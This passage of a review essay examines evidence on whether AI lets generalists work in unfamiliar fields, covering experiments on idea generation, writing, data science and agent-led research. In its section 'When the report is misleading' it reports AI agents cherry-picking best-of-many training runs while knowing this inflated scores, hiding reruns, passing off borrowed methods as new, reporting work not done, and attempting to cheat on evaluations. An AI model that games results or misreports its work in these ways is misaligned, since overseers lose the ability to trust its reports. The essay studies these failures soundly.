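But people with AI were worse at choosing among their ideas. Each person or pair came up with five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people and pairs with AI. (Picking at random would succeed 20% of the time.) The AI users still ended up with better ideas, because all five were better. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI may flatter its users, or that people think less critically about ideas they did not come up with themselves. They also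 note that participants may not have asked the AI to help them choose, so this was not a test of the AI's judgment.

Proposals written with AI were more than twice as long, which may have impressed the judges. The participants also had more in common with each other than people who work on AI policy do. A chemist and a marketer who work on toothpaste at the same company probably each know a fair amount about the other's job.

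### Near fields and distant ones

*Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) describes an experiment at IG, a British financial technology company, that tested what happens when people work further from their own field. Three groups of employees planned and then wrote an article for the company's website. Web analysts did this regularly in their jobs, marketing specialists did related work, and the third group, data scientists and software developers, did nothing like it.

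With AI, all three groups planned the article equally well. The marketing specialists also matched the web analysts at writing it, but the technologists did not. They tended to edit the AI's draft as if it were technical documentation, cutting calls to action and phrases that would have attracted readers. One data scientist admitted adding "random stuff" to make the article sound more like marketing.

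Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, conclude that AI helps people do the work of neighbouring occupations more than that of distant ones, and helps more with planning than with execution. The sample was very small, as Charter points out. Still, the result resembles the made-up case in which people need a moderate amount of knowledge to benefit. AI might enable a generalist who knows a little marketing to do a marketer's work, but not a brilliant programmer who knows none.

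Larger experiments also show that AI helps people who start behind. Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve. People with more education did better by 0.548 standard deviations without AI, but by only 0.139 with it. On a second task, done without AI, participants who had relied heavily on the tool did well only if they had also put sustained effort into the first task. People can therefore perform better with AI without learning much.

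*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) complicates the case for prior knowledge. Participants taught themselves a technical subject with or without AI, and neither their grades nor what they already knew predicted how much AI helped them. The benefit depended on their skill at drawing out, filtering and verifying the AI's answers, and people who lacked this skill gained little or even did worse. The participants stood in for people early in their careers, so they may all have known too little about the subject for differences in knowledge to matter. But the finding leaves open the possibility that checking is partly a general skill that people could use across fields.

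Only one of these experiments compared generalists and specialists directly, and it found advantages for both. According to HCL Review's *Grounded GenAI Rewires Work* (2026), a podcast summary, researchers gave some of a company's 316 employees an AI tool that drew on the company's own knowledge. Generalists' productivity rose more, while colleagues asked specialists for advice more often than before.

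### More influence, fewer topics

AI broadened the ideas of individuals at Procter & Gamble, but it may narrow what a whole profession works on. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and found about 311,000 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

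To measure the range of topics, they used a language model to place every paper on a map, with similar papers close together, and compared how much of the map equal-sized batches of papers covered. Papers that used AI covered 4.63% less than papers that did not. AI use was also associated with 22% less engagement between scientists. The range most likely narrows because AI works best where data are plentiful, so scientists who use it concentrate on the same areas.

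The career figures probably overstate what AI does for a scientist, because ambitious people at well-funded laboratories may adopt it first. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but that comparison cannot rule out every such difference. Most of the papers used older kinds of AI, such as programs that classify images, rather than chatbots that can explain another field. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, a 2026 paper that discusses these results, describes AI's overall effect on scientific creativity as ambiguous in theory.

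For generalists, the main lesson of the study is that a tool that widens one person's reach may not widen a field's. If everyone asks similar models for ideas from other fields, those ideas may become common. Knowledge of a field with little data might then be worth more, though nobody has tested this.

### Finishing a task without understanding it

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 16.8% of ChatGPT use at work involves tasks outside the user's own occupation. The researchers watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists spend 30 minutes on a data-science task with an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps by itself.

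The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The instructions explained that the data did not record who had left, so participants had to find a reasonable substitute. Left to itself, the agent chose a circular one. It might, for example, assume that employees who work long hours and seldom meet their manager are the ones who leave, then train a model to predict leaving from hours and meetings. The model appears to be more than 90% accurate, but it has only learned the agent's own rule, so the score is no evidence that it can predict who actually leaves.

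Eleven of the 15 participants who trained a model submitted one with this flaw. Two of the people with more data-science expertise realised that their model was circular, but none of the novices did. The novices submitted more complete work but averaged 22% on questions about what they had made, compared with 51% for the experts. Two designers handed in everything the task required but could not explain any of it.

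Even among the eight experts, three scored zero on understanding, and those who did badly had left almost everything to the agent. Participants who trusted AI more were also more confident in their work, though their work was no better. The study is too small to support firm conclusions, and participants had half an hour for a task that job applicants originally had days to complete. With more time, the experts might have finished and the novices might have asked more questions.

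### What agents cannot yet judge

If AI could check its own work, a generalist would need much less knowledge of the field. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with the main questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. They gave each question to an agent, along with six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and access to specialised chips. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' work.

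The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faults on rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. This surprised the study's collaborators, since nine of the 11 who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six.

The agents had started with ideas much like the researchers' own, then dropped them after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. After a few methods failed, the other concluded that no such method could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

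The most important finding for generalists is that the agents gave similar weight to fatal and minor criticisms. When they asked for criticism, AI reviewers raised many of the faults that the human experts later did, but listed the fatal ones among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats. One reviewing tool even recommended accepting early drafts. A generalist can therefore get a good list of objections from AI, but still has to know which ones are fatal. People with interactional expertise learn this kind of thing from insiders.

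The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have affected the design. Still, a second run on one of the questions with a different model had much the same problems. The results fit the expectation in MATS Research's interviews that Connectors will benefit as AI takes over running experiments. But choosing a good experiment takes depth in the research, so the results aren't evidence that knowing many fields will be an advantage.

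### When the report is misleading

The agents in that study wrote poor but mostly honest papers. Agents were less honest in a test by Epoch AI, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a better way to train a language model. The benchmark was a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

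GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, or 15% after accounting for its slower training. Fable 5's method did not help at all. Yet both write-ups implied success. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs and used the best results, and their working notes showed that they knew this would inflate their scores.

The trick works because results vary by chance. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of one point from run to run. The best of ten runs will score about 51.5 on average, so anyone who sees only that run will think the method adds a point and a half.

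A generalist who knows some statistics could ask how many runs there were without knowing anything about training language models. But one write-up did not mention the reruns and the other mentioned them only in passing, so the answer was in the logs. Both write-ups also presented borrowed methods as new, which only a reader who knew the earlier research would notice. Owen and Bye conclude that a human has to check all such work carefully, which reduces the benefit of delegating it.

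The problem also occurs outside AI research. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports on 135 papers that nine AI agents wrote to follow up work by scientists at US national laboratories. None met all the conditions the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. A patient outsider could catch many of these faults by comparing the paper with the records, but it is harder to judge whether an honest paper is any good.

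Professional evaluators also struggle to measure what AI models can do. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) describes how METR tried to estimate the length of software tasks that the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure reliable.

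### How fast the limits are moving

Results like these go out of date quickly. The Procter & Gamble experiment used a model that is now several generations old. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast". Newer models did better on their test but still failed to match the human method, even though they already knew it.

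But progress is uneven. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of Kirgis's team published in AI as Normal Technology, argues that agents improve fastest at tasks where success is easy to verify, such as making existing software more efficient. The team plans to repeat its test regularly to see how quickly agents' judgment improves.

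How much depth a user needs probably depends on how reliable AI is at the task. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI in university teaching, reviews earlier experiments and finds that AI tended to help weaker users most when its output was reliably good or supplied expertise they lacked. When users had to decide which output to accept, the results were often unequal or harmful. As AI becomes reliable at more tasks, generalists should be able to use it safely in more fields, starting with those where a computer can check the answer.

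Policy advice will probably be among the last of these because it is so hard to check. None of the experiments tested whether AI helps people find faults in finished work from outside their own field, which is what an adviser who relies on AI most needs to know.
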